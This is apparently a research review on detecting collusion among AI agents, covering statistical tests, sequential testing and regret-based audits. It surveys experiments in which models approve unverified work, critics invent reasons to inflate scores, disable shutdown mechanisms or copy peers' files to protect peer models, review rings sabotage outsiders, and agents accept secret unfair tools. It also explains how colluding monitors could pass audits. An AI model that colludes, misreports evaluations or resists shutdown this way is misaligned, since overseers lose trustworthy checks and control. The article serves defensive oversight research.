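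The monitor may have caught fewer of its own family's errors because they are harder for any monitor to spot. To check, the tester can give both sets of errors to a second monitor from an unrelated family and compare each monitor's gap in catch rate between the sets. If the second monitor catches 90% of each set, this comparison takes about 560 verdicts for each of the four combinations of monitor and author. The total rises from 660 verdicts to about 2,200 because four estimates now contribute noise.

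Smaller differences also take more trials to detect. Suppose a monitor misses 29% of errors when the text carries a related model's name and 22% when it carries an unrelated model's name. If the tester uses different errors for each name, the test needs about 1,000 errors per name. Showing the monitor the same texts under both names takes fewer, because differences in difficulty between texts no longer affect the comparison. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends paired comparisons of this kind for AI evaluations generally. If the monitor misses 11% of the errors only under the related name and 4% only under the unrelated name, about 390 texts are enough, each judged twice.

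When debaters may not be equally strong, the tester has to estimate the baseline from their contests off the margin. For f = 10%, a test with equal numbers of contests on and off the margin needs about 2,600 of each, compared with 1,300 in total when the baseline is known. Contests off the margin are usually plentiful, though. With ten of them for every contest on the margin, the tester needs only about 1,430 on the margin.

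A wrong baseline is worse than an uncertain one. Suppose honest debaters on the margin win 51% of the time because they try slightly harder. A test with 32,500 contests and an assumed baseline of 50% would flag them 90% of the time, as often as it would flag a pair that threw 2% of its contests. As in basketball, more data would not help. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar limit in a real auction market, where bids from supposedly independent bidders were so strongly correlated that a longer record did not lower the threshold for detecting collusion.

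Contests on the margin may also be rare. If a debater needs eight wins in 15 debates to be kept, one of average strength has a 21% chance of being on the margin, with exactly seven wins, before the last debate. With random pairings, about a third of last-round debates then have exactly one debater on the margin. Collecting 48 such debates takes about 145 last-round debates, or about 2,200 debates across all 15 rounds. Collecting 1,300 takes about 59,000 debates in total.

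### Repeated questions

All these numbers assume that the contests are independent. If two debaters meet 20 times on the same question, the one with the easier side may win nearly every time, and the 20 results then contain little more information than one. Statisticians describe the loss with the design effect, the factor by which dependence multiplies the required sample:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

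With m = 20 contests per question and a correlation of ρ = 0.2 between their results, the design effect is 4.8, which raises the number of contests needed from 1,300 to about 6,200.

Miller measured how much this matters in three standard tests of language models. DROP, a reading test with about 16 questions on each passage, had a true standard error 3.05 times the naive estimate. The required sample grows with the square of that ratio, so DROP needs about nine times as many questions as the naive calculation suggests. A mathematics test that repeats each problem in ten languages needs about 3.5 times as many, and another reading test needs only 1.2 times as many.

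An analyst who overlooks the dependence will also raise too many false alarms. If the true standard error is 3.05 times the assumed one, a threshold meant to flag 1% of honest pairs will flag about 22%.

### Many pairs and few colluders

A group of 100 agents has 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs. If all the agents are honest, a test with a 1% false-alarm rate will still flag about 50 pairs. To keep the chance of even one false alarm at 1%, the tester can divide the 1% among the pairs, which gives each pair a false-alarm rate of about two in a million.

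This correction raises zα from 2.33 to 4.61, which less than triples the number of contests needed per pair. Detecting a pair that throws half its contests on the margin takes about 130 contests instead of 48. At f = 10%, the number rises from 1,300 to about 3,500. Testing every pair separately adds far more contests than the correction does. At 130 each, 4,950 pairs need about 650,000.

*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, offers two standard corrections that are less strict. It applies them to every comparison, so a user cannot test many pairs and correct only for the interesting ones. Holm's method also limits the chance of any false alarm, but relaxes the threshold slightly after each flag. The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of flags that are false. If the tester sets that share at 10%, the method flags the 50 most suspicious pairs if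 the fiftieth has a p-value (the probability of a result at least that extreme under honest play) of no more than 50 × 0.1 / 4,950, or about one in a thousand. This is much less strict than two in a million, but only when many pairs look suspicious. Detectors that search for the most suspicious group of three or more agents have even more comparisons to correct for.

When collusion is rare, a test that looks accurate can produce mostly false accusations. Suppose one pair in 1,000 colludes, and a test has 90% power and a 1% false-alarm rate. Out of 100,000 pairs:

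| | Pairs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Colluding | 100 | 90 |
| Honest | 99,900 | 999 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 flags are correct, or about 8%.

If chance is the only cause of false alarms, a modest amount of extra data fixes this. At a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000, the test would flag about ten honest pairs, and 90% of the pairs it flagged would be colluding. Reaching that rate takes 94 contests per pair instead of 48 for pairs that throw half their contests on the margin.

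Retesting takes even fewer contests. The operator can have only the 1,089 flagged pairs play another 48 contests each, and accuse those that the test flags again. About 81 colluding pairs and ten honest ones would be flagged both times, so 89% of the accusations would be correct, but overall power would fall from 90% to 81%. The second test has to use only new contests, because the pairs were selected for their suspicious results in the old ones. An honest pair that was flagged because its members share blind spots will probably be flagged again, since retesting removes only false alarms caused by chance.

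### Pooling pairs

A tester who wants to know whether anyone in a group is colluding can pool all the pairs' contests in one test. If 5% of the pairs each throw half their contests on the margin, 2.5% of all contests are thrown. Detecting this takes about 20,800 contests in total, or about four per pair. The result would not identify the pairs responsible, but the operator could use it to decide whether a larger search was worthwhile.

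Pooling works badly when colluders are very rare. If only one pair in 1,000 throws half its contests, the share of thrown contests across the group is 0.05%, and the pooled test needs about 52 million contests. Testing each pair separately would take far fewer. Even a tiny error in the baseline could hide an effect this small.

As a compromise, the tester can pool contests within groups that have a reason to cooperate, as Duggan and Levitt did with pairs of stables. For AI agents, the natural groups are model families or copies of the same model. The tester should choose the groups before looking at the results, because searching all possible groupings brings back the multiple-comparisons problem.

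### Stopping early

A fixed plan of 48 contests wastes effort if the first 20 already make the answer clear. But the tester cannot rerun the usual test after every contest and stop at the first significant result. With enough contests, this method would flag every honest pair, because chance alone would eventually push each pair's record past the threshold.

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test avoids this problem. It keeps a running likelihood ratio of collusion to honest play, which starts at 1. If the tester is looking for f = 50%, each win by the debater on the margin multiplies the ratio by 0.75 / 0.5 = 1.5, and each loss multiplies it by 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5. The tester flags the pair when the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α and clears it when the ratio falls to β/(1 − α), where α is the false-alarm rate and β is the chance of missing collusion. With α = 1% and β = 10%, these limits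 are 90 and about 0.1, so twelve straight wins would flag the pair and four straight losses would clear it.

*Optimal curtailed designs for single arm phase II clinical trials* (2019) gives formulas for the average length of such a test. For a colluding pair, the average is

[β ln(β/(1 − α)) + (1 − β) ln((1 − β)/α)] / [p₁ ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))]

With the numbers above, this comes to 3.82 / 0.131, or about 29 contests. A similar formula gives about 15 for an honest pair. The table compares these averages with the fixed plan, at a 1% false-alarm rate and 90% power. In practice the averages are slightly higher, because the ratio usually jumps past a limit instead of landing on it.

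| Share of contests thrown | Fixed plan | Sequential average, honest pair | Sequential average, colluding pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48 | 15 | 29 |
| 20% | 321 | 109 | 190 |
| 10% | 1,300 | 440 | 760 |
| 2% | 32,500 | 11,100 | 19,100 |

The savings are in line with general results. For a continuous version of the problem, Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026) proved in *The relative efficiency of sequential tests* that Wald's test cuts the average sample size by between 36% and 75% when the two error rates are equal. The saving grows as the test becomes more accurate.

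Sequential testing helps most when there are many pairs to screen. Suppose the tester checks all 4,950 pairs for f = 50% with the strict false-alarm rate of two in a million. Clearing an honest pair takes about 16 contests, hardly more than before, because the stricter rule raises only the upper limit. If nearly all the pairs are honest, the whole screening takes about 80,000 contests instead of 650,000.

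The tester has to decide in advance what share of thrown contests to look for. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) uses tests for a biased coin to show what happens when this guess is wrong. The test with a fixed number of tosses needed 280, while Wald's test took an average of 138 if the coin was fair and 139 if it had the expected bias. When the coin was more biased than expected, the average fell to 76. When it was less biased, the average rose to 235, and both tests missed the bias about half the time. Colluders who throw fewer contests than the tester expects would likewise be harder to detect.

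In another version of the test, the tester never clears a pair and flags it only if the likelihood ratio reaches 1/α, which is 100 for a 1% false-alarm rate. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) notes that this version is equivalent to Wald's test without the lower limit. An honest pair has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching that level, however long the test runs. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) describes the principle as a bet against the honest hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. A bettor who starts with $1 and cannot borrow has at most a 1% chance of ever holding $100. Statisticians call the bettor's winnings an e-value.

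A test that stays valid whenever it is stopped suits AI evaluations, which often end when the money runs out. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026) uses such a test on AI models for this reason, and bets on whole blocks of related items where single items are not independent. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) also lets the auditor choose what to test next based on earlier results. An operator could therefore give more contests to the pairs that look most suspicious without losing control of the false-alarm rate. If the operator screens many pairs, the evidence against each one must still pass a higher limit.

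### Choosing stakes, opponents and questions

Unlike Duggan and Levitt, who had to rely on existing tournaments, an AI operator can choose at random which debater has more to gain from a contest. This solves several of the problems above.

Suppose Ann is stronger than Ben and wins 70% of their honest debates. Before each debate, the operator tosses a coin to decide which of them will have the result count towards selection. The debater picked by the coin wins 70% of the time when it is Ann and 30% when it is Ben, which averages to exactly 50%. The average is the same for any difference in strength, so the operator knows the baseline without estimating it. The test can also use every debate, because each result counts towards one debater's selection.

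Random stakes also keep the test valid when questions repeat. Ann may win all 20 debates on one question, but each new coin toss still gives her an even chance of holding the stake. If the stakes don't affect honest play, the number of debates won by whoever holds the stake follows the distribution for independent coin tosses, even though the debate results are not independent. The false-alarm rate therefore stays at 1% without a correction for the design effect.

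The method assumes that honest debaters perform equally well whatever the stakes, which is false if they try harder when a result matters. Telling only the opponent about the coin toss prevents this, but the opponent might still make less effort because it has nothing to gain. If so, it should also make less effort against a debater it has never met. The operator can test this by swapping one in, because an opponent that gives way only to Ann is much more suspicious than one that gives way to everybody.

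Operators can also replay a single contest to help tell whether its result was fixed, which was not possible with the sumo records. Suppose a debater loses a suspicious contest, and the operator replays it many times from the same starting point with the stakes removed. If the debater wins 90% of the replays, it had a 10% chance of losing the original honestly. If the prior odds of a fix were even, the probability that it threw the original contest is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), or about 91%. The replays have to be fair, but a debater that remembers the original or recognises a test might behave differently.

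Replays are less useful for estimating how a pair behaves in general, because they reduce the randomness in the agents' answers but not the variation that comes from which questions the tester picked. In Miller's example, asking a model every question twice removes a third of the variance in its average score, asking six times removes five-ninths, and no number of repeats can remove more than two-thirds. After a few replays, new questions are a better use of the budget.

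### An audit for pricing algorithms

All these calculations start from a simple model of honest play. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes a test for algorithms that set market prices, and it assumes much less. The test can be applied to one seller at a time, without messages or source code, and has a proven bound on how much data is enough.

The test is based on regret, the extra profit that a seller could have made by pricing differently while everyone else did the same as before. A seller that competes should learn to respond well to the market, and its regret should shrink. A seller that holds its price up as part of a collusive arrangement passes up profits that it could make by undercutting its rival. If the seller's cost is c, its calibrated regret over T rounds is

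R = max over σ of (1/T) Σₜ [u(σ(pₜ)) − u(pₜ)]

where pₜ is the price in round t, u(p) is the price minus the cost, multiplied by the demand at that price, and σ is a rule that replaces each price with another, such as "charge 0.60 whenever you charged 0.66".

A seller's prices are plausibly non-collusive for a range of costs if, for at least one cost in that range, calibrated regret goes to zero as the number of rounds grows. The term includes "plausibly" because the regulator usually doesn't know the true cost and gives the seller the benefit of the doubt.

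The definition lets sellers use private information, even if it makes their prices move together. Two hotels that both charge more on weekdays may both know that business travellers are in town. But private information can also cause a weaker test to miss collusion. In one example, two sellers would charge about 0.50 and 0.55 if they competed. One of them can recognise customers who won't pay much, and it charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. It would earn less by charging everyone any single price, so a test that compared its pricing only with fixed prices would clear it. Calibrated regret is calculated for each price separately, which shows that the seller would earn more by charging 0.60 whenever it now charges 0.66.

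To calculate regret, the auditor needs to know what would have happened at prices the seller did not charge. The test requires the algorithm to choose its prices partly at random and record the probabilities. If it charges a price 5% of the time, the auditor multiplies the sales in those rounds by 20 and counts zero in all other rounds, which gives the right demand on average. The auditor then calculates regret using the cost most favourable to the seller, adds a margin of error, and passes the seller if the total is at most twice a target level r.

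According to the main theorem, the number of rounds needed is

T = 2 ln(2k²/α) × (k p̄/r)² × (1/π + 1)²

where k is the number of possible prices, p̄ is the highest price, π is the smallest probability with which the algorithm tries any price, and α is the error rate. With this much data, a seller whose regret is at most r passes with probability at least 1 − α, and one whose regret is at least 2r at every plausible cost fails with at least the same probability.

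With ten prices up to 1, a target regret of 0.05, a 2% minimum probability for each price and a 1% error rate, the formula gives about two billion rounds, although the proof in the appendix requires four times as many. The bound is so large partly because it holds even if demand changes from round to round in the worst possible way, whereas the figure of 1,300 debates assumes that honest results behave like coin tosses. The bound is also a sufficient amount of data, not a necessary one, so fewer rounds may be enough in practice.

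Hartline, Wang and Zhang's *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) drops the requirement that the algorithm sometimes try every price, but its bound has the same form. They call the bound large and consider the audit best suited to online markets with very frequent sales. They also show that a colluding seller can pass the audit. In simulations of a million rounds, two learning algorithms usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the competitive 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1, but about 0.003 if the auditor considered a cost of 0.3 plausible. With a threshold of 0.006, the seller would fail if the auditor knew its true cost, but pass if the auditor considered 0.3 plausible.

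The audit would be hard to apply to debate because it relies on visible actions, such as setting a price, and a debater's effort is hidden. It fits monitors better, since they visibly approve or flag work and the operator can score each verdict against planted errors. But a monitor could approve bad work only when it comes from one partner and still be correct in 95% of its approvals. Replacing all its approvals with flags would lower its score, so the audit would find no regret over them and the monitor would pass.

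*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) mentions a version of calibrated regret in which the replacement can also depend on the context. If the context includes the author's name, the auditor can check whether the monitor would have scored better by flagging more of this partner's work. That would expose the favouritism if most of the partner's approved work was bad, but the auditor would need enough verdicts on each author's work.

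## Experiments in which AI agents grade, review or compete with each other

Researchers have recently put language models into games and mock workplaces where the models are supposed to check or beat each other. Some of what the agents did would leave traces in the results much like those left by collusion in sport. But the stakes are artificial, such as points, imaginary papers or the pretended shutdown of another model, and several of the set-ups introduced the idea of cheating to the agents. The rates of collusion in these experiments are therefore poor estimates of how often deployed agents collude, though the experiments are more useful for working out what an outsider would see if deployed agents did collude.

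### Approving work that nobody checked

*Emergent collusion in long-horizon LLM agent interaction* (Shi, Zhang and Yang, 2026) introduced the game that Luo and colleagues used. Two agents may accept each other's work only after reading a log, but the log is too long to send. Shi and colleagues ran ten-episode games with ten models, and Luo and colleagues report that in 93.6% of those runs both agents accepted each other's work without the log at least once. The share of episodes in which both did so varied much more between models, from 14% for Gemma 4 31B to 85% for Gemini 3.7 Flash on the ten task sequences that Luo and colleagues kept for testing. Better performance did not guarantee less collusion, since Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest success rate on its own tasks and colluded in 82% of episodes.

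The reward explains why. An agent earns 10 points if its verdict matches the truth about its peer's work, and another 10 if the peer's verdict on its own work does. Suppose the peer's work is correct with probability p, and the agent has no log to tell it more. Its own verdict then earns on average

10p if it accepts, and 10(1 − p) if it rejects

so accepting pays more whenever the peer is right more than half the time. At the 87% in this game, accepting earns 8.7 points and rejecting 1.3. Both agents also collect points for both verdicts. Two agents that always accept average 17.4 points each per episode, while two that always follow the rule average 2.6. The constant-sum argument for debate gives no protection in such a game, because the agents gain together.

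A designer might try to repair this by penalising the acceptance of bad work. Luo and colleagues worked out how large the penalty would have to be if a correct verdict earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and accepting bad work costs a further λ. Accepting blindly still pays as long as

λ < (4p − 2)/(1 − p)

The penalty has to exceed about 11 points at p = 0.87 and 196 points at p = 0.99, so more competent agents require a harsher penalty.

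Luo and colleagues therefore trained a model, Qwen3.6-27B, with a reward that depends on whether the agent has the log. Without the log, rejecting earns 0 and accepting loses 1, whether or not the work was good. With the log, a correct verdict earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, so an agent can't do best by rejecting everything. During training, the agents still saw the original points and were told that their rejections were wrong. After 192 practice runs of six episodes each, the share of episodes in which both agents accepted without the log fell from 65.0% to 1.0%, with no detectable loss of skill at the tasks. When the rules let agents send the whole log and it arrived, the trained model accepted about as often as before.

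An auditor reading the untrained model's records would have to notice that more pairs of agents accepted each other's work as the episodes went on. None of the ten pairs did so in the first episode, one did in the second, two in the third, six in the fourth and all ten in the sixth. The verdicts also lost their value as a check. The untrained agents judged 200 pieces of work without being able to see a full log, and they accepted 21 of the 26 wrong pieces (81%) and 71% of the correct ones.

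In sport, the closest equivalent to mutual approval is the arranged draw in chess, since neither side loses anything by it. The analyst has to look for too many joint approvals, as Moul and Nye looked for too many draws. The same pair's first episode, or a new pair of the same model, is a good baseline because it shows how the agents behave before they learn.

### Collusion or a badly rewarded rule

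It is debatable whether these agents colluded. The operator gave them a rule they could satisfy only by rejecting everything, then told them they were wrong when they did. So each agent had a reason to start accepting, regardless of what the other did.

Luo and colleagues also paired trained agents with untrained ones, and the results support this reading. The trained agents accepted without the log in only 8.5% of their verdicts. Their untrained partners still did so in 69.0%, only slightly less than the 72.5% when both agents were untrained. If the untrained agents had been accepting in return for the same favour, they would have been expected to stop when their partners didn't repay it. They carried on, so repayment was probably not why they accepted.

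On the other hand, the agents were told to maximise their reward while complying with the verdict policy, and they ignored the policy. Some pairs also made a deal, which would count as collusion under any definition. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) ran a shorter version of the game and collected 45 runs in which both agents had accepted twice. In nine of these, the agents had explicitly agreed to accept. One Gemini agent proposed, "let's agree to accept if our conclusions seem reasonable".

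A badly rewarded rule seems to explain the other 36 better. They still loosely fit the role-based definition of tacit collusion, because each agent was supposed to check the other, learned from repeated rewards to stop, and earned points when the other stopped too. The operator would be left with unchecked work in either case, but the remedy depends on the cause. If agents accept because of a rule they can't satisfy, changing the rule should be enough.

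Cahyono told the agents that complete logs would now fit, then planted faulty work for one of them to review. Agents that had been colluding accepted it in 2 of 135 cases, and agents with no memory of earlier episodes never accepted it. The colluding agents could still check work, and they were not just repeating their last verdict.

### When the reward stops or the partner leaves

Removing the reward was much less effective. Cahyono saved each pair's history when both agents accepted for the second time, then resumed it under different conditions, so each pair served as its own comparison. He used 15 histories from each of three models. The table gives the percentage of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

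| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None; the reward continues | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops without notice | 78 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops, with a notice to the agents | 56 | 100 | 97 |
| 10-point penalty for accepting without the log, unexplained | 66 | 100 | 98 |
| Same penalty, with an audit message naming the violation | 19 | 82 | 86 |
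| Reward stops and a fresh agent replaces one of the pair | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward stops and both agents lose their memory | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Pairs that had never received a reward did not collude over ten episodes, so the reward was necessary to start the collusion but not to maintain it. Cahyono thinks that starting to collude was a reasonable adaptation to an impossible rule, and that the real problem was continuing. That seems fair, because the agents were told in the notice that the rule had not changed, and they could no longer gain points by breaking it.

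The zeros for replacing one agent are misleading because an episode counted only if both agents accepted unverified work, and the new agent always refused. The remaining agent still accepted unverified work in 73% of its verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99% for DeepSeek and 56% for Gemini. Telling GPT-6-Luna that it had a new partner made no difference, and none of its stated reasons mentioned the replacement.

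This is a problem for the methods from sport. In sumo, the excess wins disappeared in bouts against clean wrestlers, so the obvious test for AI agents is to swap in a new partner and see whether the leniency stops. On that test, the DeepSeek agents would have looked merely careless, because they were just as lenient towards a stranger. The other two models became stricter, from 88% to 73% for GPT-6-Luna and from 100% to 56% for Gemini. Detecting the GPT-6-Luna difference with a 1% false-alarm rate and 90% power would take about 180 independent verdicts with each partner.

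A fresh copy of the same model is a much better baseline. With the reward off, fresh GPT-6-Luna agents accepted in none of 146 verdicts, so a few acceptances from an experienced agent would show that it had changed. The cause could still be either a deal with its partner or a bad reward.

If the reward continued, replacing an agent did not stop the joint acceptances for long. Within five episodes, collusion had formed again in half of the GPT-6-Luna runs, compared with 2 of 15 runs when both agents were fresh. For Gemini, collusion formed in 13 of 15 runs after a replacement and 4 of 15 with two fresh agents. DeepSeek pairs colluded in every run in both conditions. Choosing a replacement from a different model family gave little protection, since collusion returned in 69 of 90 such runs.

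Cahyono's results suggest that a tester who erases agents' memories to check whether a pattern depends on past meetings should erase all of them. Agents could often reconstruct the habit from whatever part of the record remained. Deleting only the private notes had little effect in any of the models, even though Luo and colleagues found that agents usually persuade themselves to break the rule in such notes. Deleting the past chat ended collusion in GPT-6-Luna, reduced it to 45% in Gemini and had no effect on DeepSeek.

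These rates may overstate how persistent collusion is, because Cahyono used only pairs that had begun colluding within ten episodes. All the main runs involved checking computer code. The agents could see their entire history, whereas many deployed agents work from summaries.

### Scores that keep another model running

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter and colleagues, 2026) studied whether one AI model would protect another from being shut down. The first model, the critic, has to evaluate the second, which will be shut down if it does poorly. Nobody tells the critic to prevent this. It is told only how well the two have worked together before. All eight models tested sometimes protected the other model, for instance by putting errors in their reports, disabling the shutdown mechanism or copying the other model's files to another server.

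*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication, describes the scoring task, in which a critic model marks 20 of another model's answers against a benchmark. The operator will retire the other model if its score falls below a threshold, and the answers are bad enough that an honest critic would fail it. In another version, the critic grades a year of financial results from A to C. The company has made steady losses and deserves a C, which triggers the shutdown. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that Gemini 3 Pro invented elaborate technical reasons for marking wrong answers as right, so that the score would clear the threshold.

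The most striking rates in this research are for behaviour other than critics inflating scores. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials with a peer that had cooperated with it, and Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's files in up to 97% of trials.

One more point is worth far more at the threshold than anywhere else. Suppose a model needs 12 correct answers out of 20 and an honest critic would usually find 8 to 11. If critics protect their peers, scores of 12 and 13 should be unusually common and scores just below 12 should be rare, just as sumo wrestlers finished with eight wins unusually often and with seven unusually rarely. The cluster should move if the operator moves the threshold, and disappear if critics mark the same answers without being told that anything depends on the score.

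This test would rule out extra effort more easily than Duggan and Levitt could with sumo wrestlers. A wrestler with seven wins may fight harder, but here the answers are fixed before the critic sees them, so the other model can't improve them by trying harder. If an excess of narrow passes appears only when shutdown is at stake, it must come from the marking.

It still wouldn't show an arrangement between the two models, because the peer asks for nothing and gives nothing in return. The critics did protect cooperative peers more than uncooperative ones, which looks a little like repaying a favour, but the history of cooperation was only a description the researchers had written. The replication also replaced the peer with a human employee who would lose their job. The models protected the employee about as much, so this does not look like loyalty among AI systems. Perhaps they avoid harming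 anyone they grade. Potter and colleagues do not know the cause. Their suggestions include role-playing and safety training that gave the models too broad an idea of harm.

Whatever the motive, the operator can't rely on the scores. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead tended to refuse the task openly and say that shutting down its peer was unethical, so the operator would at least know not to expect an honest score.

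The replication confirmed the direction of the effect in most scenarios, but not its size. Results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original, while some for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. When the original researchers reran Gemini 3 Flash with an unchanged set-up, they got different results too. Apparently, a provider can change a model enough to affect how often it is lenient while keeping the model's name the same. Anyone comparing a critic suspected of collusion with an honest baseline should therefore run both at the same time, because otherwise they might mistake the effect of a model update for collusion.

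### Rings that mark down outsiders

Collusion can also hurt competitors directly. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Reviews Gate Access*, simulated a conference in which 50 agents submit papers and review each other's work for ten rounds. Ten of the agents form two rings of five. A ring member may give an ally's paper the top score, and any reviewer may sabotage a rival's paper by scoring it two levels lower than it deserves. The organisers audit 1% of dishonest reviews and bar any reviewer they catch from submitting papers for two rounds.

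The table shows how often agents took an opportunity to sabotage an outsider. The ranges cover two versions of the submission rules.

| Model | Goal given to ring members | Ring members | Other reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Acceptances for the whole ring | 75–80% | 12–20% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Acceptances for their own papers | 39% | 12% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | Acceptances for the whole ring | 30–32% | 11–13% |
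| Qwen3.7-Flash | Acceptances for their own papers | 26% | 15% |

Incentives explain part of this. Suppose a reviewer sabotages a paper that would have been accepted, and one of 100 rejected papers, chosen at random, takes its place. A reviewer with two papers among the 100 has a 2% chance of getting one accepted this way. A ring of five reviewers with two papers each has a 10% chance, while the saboteur's risk of being audited stays the same. An agent that values the other members' acceptances as much as its own therefore gains five times as much, on average, from each act of sabotage.

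But when Li and colleagues told ring members to count only their own papers, a gap remained in both models. Simple numerical agents with the same selfish goal showed no gap, so the payoffs don't explain it. Li and colleagues relate it to earlier findings that language models favour members of their own group. The agents may also have just been playing the role of ring members, since they were given designated allies and a sabotage option.

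Ring members also usually kept their agreements. DeepSeek agents gave allies the top score in 88–100% of opportunities, and Qwen agents did so in 83–100%. When DeepSeek agents chose their own allies, they honoured 69–93% of their pacts. The members in Li and colleagues' main runs shared a goal, so their behaviour doesn't show that selfish agents would be as reliable. Xing and Brian's analysis of human reviewer rings suggests that a selfish colluder would break the agreement if the ring had only one round.

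A collusion ring therefore shows up as a group whose members score allies too high and outsiders too low. This resembles the pattern between sumo stables, where the results of other pairs of wrestlers from the same two stables helped predict a given bout, except that wrestlers could not mark down a rival they weren't fighting.

If an auditor knew the honest score of every paper, a DeepSeek ring member would be easy to identify. The sabotage rate is 75% for ring members and 12% for other reviewers, so flagging anyone who sabotages at least four of seven papers would catch 93% of ring members and wrongly flag about 0.5% of the others. Telling 30% from 13%, as with Qwen, would take about 65 reviews per reviewer, and telling 26% from 15% would take about 160, but few reviewers handle that many in a year.

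Real organisers would need even more reviews, because they don't know the honest score. They can compare a reviewer's scores with those of others who read the same paper, but honest reviewers often disagree. In Li and colleagues' larger conference model, adjusted to match real machine-learning conferences, a second honest committee would change 27% of decisions. A single low score is therefore poor evidence of sabotage. Auditors would get better evidence by pooling the reviews from each suspected ring, and looking for reviewers who give their allies top scores might help them find those rings.

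The experiment's prompt encouraged sabotage by stating the payoffs and offering it as an option. Each decision was a separate request to the model. The results show that membership of a ring can change how a model treats outsiders when cheating is offered, but not that agents would form rings or come up with sabotage unprompted.

### Choosing a partner

Agents' choice of opponent or reviewer may reveal collusion before any contest or review begins. *Studying Coordination and Collusion in Multi-Agent LLM Code Reviews* (2025) simulated teams in which some agents were trying to get faulty code past review. These saboteurs asked other saboteurs to review their code in 29.2–38.5% of requests, depending on the model, compared with the 20% expected if they chose at random.

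An auditor can use records of who asked whom to check whether an agent keeps requesting the same few others, without knowing whether any review was honest. Members of conference reviewing rings show a similar pattern when they bid for each other's papers. If the true baseline rate of such requests is 20%, a test with a 1% false-alarm rate and 90% power needs about 70 requests to detect a rate of 38.5%, and about 270 to detect 29.2%.

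However, random choice may be the wrong baseline. Honest authors may also prefer quick or lenient reviewers, so saboteurs who approve nearly everything would be popular with everyone. A model might also tend to pick the first name on a list. A better test would compare how often saboteurs and honest authors choose each reviewer from randomly ordered lists. If honest authors also choose saboteurs 30% of the time, saboteurs are not favoring each other.

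In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered a player in a four-player game a secret advantage to share with one other player, either a private message channel or a set of strategic hints. They told the player that the advantage was unfair to the others, and the chosen partner had to consent before it worked. GPT-4.1 accepted the hints every time and chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner in 97% of cases, compared with the third expected from random choice. DeepSeek-R1 chose Claude in 95% of cases. Claude refused every invitation, so only 3% of GPT-4.1's offers and 5% of DeepSeek-R1's led to an active alliance. An auditor who counted only the offers would have wrongly suspected Claude of colluding.

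### Accepting an unfair advantage

Zeng and Rudzicz mainly wanted to know whether models would accept such tools. They used two games. In Liar's Bar, a bluffing game, players lay cards face down and claim that they match a target card. In Cleanup, players compete to collect apples, which stop growing unless someone cleans the river. Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time, even though their explanations often described this as unfair. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused.

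The ten models that accepted unfair tools almost every time may have done so partly out of a habit of accepting whatever is offered, since they also accepted fair tools, open to every player, at least 95% of the time. Claude refused the fair tools as well, so its refusals don't show that it recognised the unfairness. Qwen2.5-72B, however, refused every unfair tool and accepted every fair one.

Both refusals depended on how the offer was worded. When Zeng and Rudzicz described the same secret tools neutrally, Qwen2.5-72B accepted the private channel 58% of the time and the hints 90%, while Claude accepted the channel every time and the hints 49%. A developer who tested these models only with an openly unfair offer would have concluded that they don't collude.

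Removing the instruction to win changed how some models behaved. GPT-4.1 accepted the hints 14% of the time, down from 100%, though it still always accepted the private channel. The open-weight models, which anyone can download, all behaved as before. Acceptance rates from a game that tells agents to maximise their score may therefore be too high for settings where nobody gives them that goal.

Four small open-weight models then played with the tools. Alliance members coordinated against the other players, and persistent gaps in scores followed. In Liar's Bar, the clearest sign of collusion would be a player failing to challenge a partner's bluff. Only the next player may challenge a claim, so letting it pass protects the bluff. This is much like a debater leaving a decisive flaw unmentioned, but it is easier to measure because the game records every hidden card and therefore every bluff.

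An analyst could compare how often a player challenges its partner's bluffs with how often it challenges other players' bluffs in similar positions. Sparing only the partner would suggest collusion rather than caution, since a cautious player would let everyone's bluffs pass. Zeng and Rudzicz introduced the tools after 20 of the 50 games and also ran games without them, so an analyst could also check whether the partner's bluffs became safer only after the tools were introduced. A general dislike of challenging would not explain that change.

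The strategic hints are weaker evidence of what agents do on their own, because players were told to challenge other players' suspected bluffs but not their partner's, so a model that did this was following instructions. The private channel is a better test of whether agents can work out a way to collude for themselves, but the experiment covered only three random seeds and models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the systems that developers would assign to check each other.

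## Experiments that test collusion detectors

Researchers have tested detectors for groups of colluding agents on episodes where they already knew which agents were colluding. In some of these tests, detectors that use the agents' internal states separated colluding groups from honest ones almost perfectly. But Mohsin and Rahman (2026) found in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* that such detectors mostly recognise agents that have been told to collude, whether or not they do. Detectors based on results or messages don't need access to the models, but they tend to need far more data or to miss most attempts at collusion.

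### Detectors that read results

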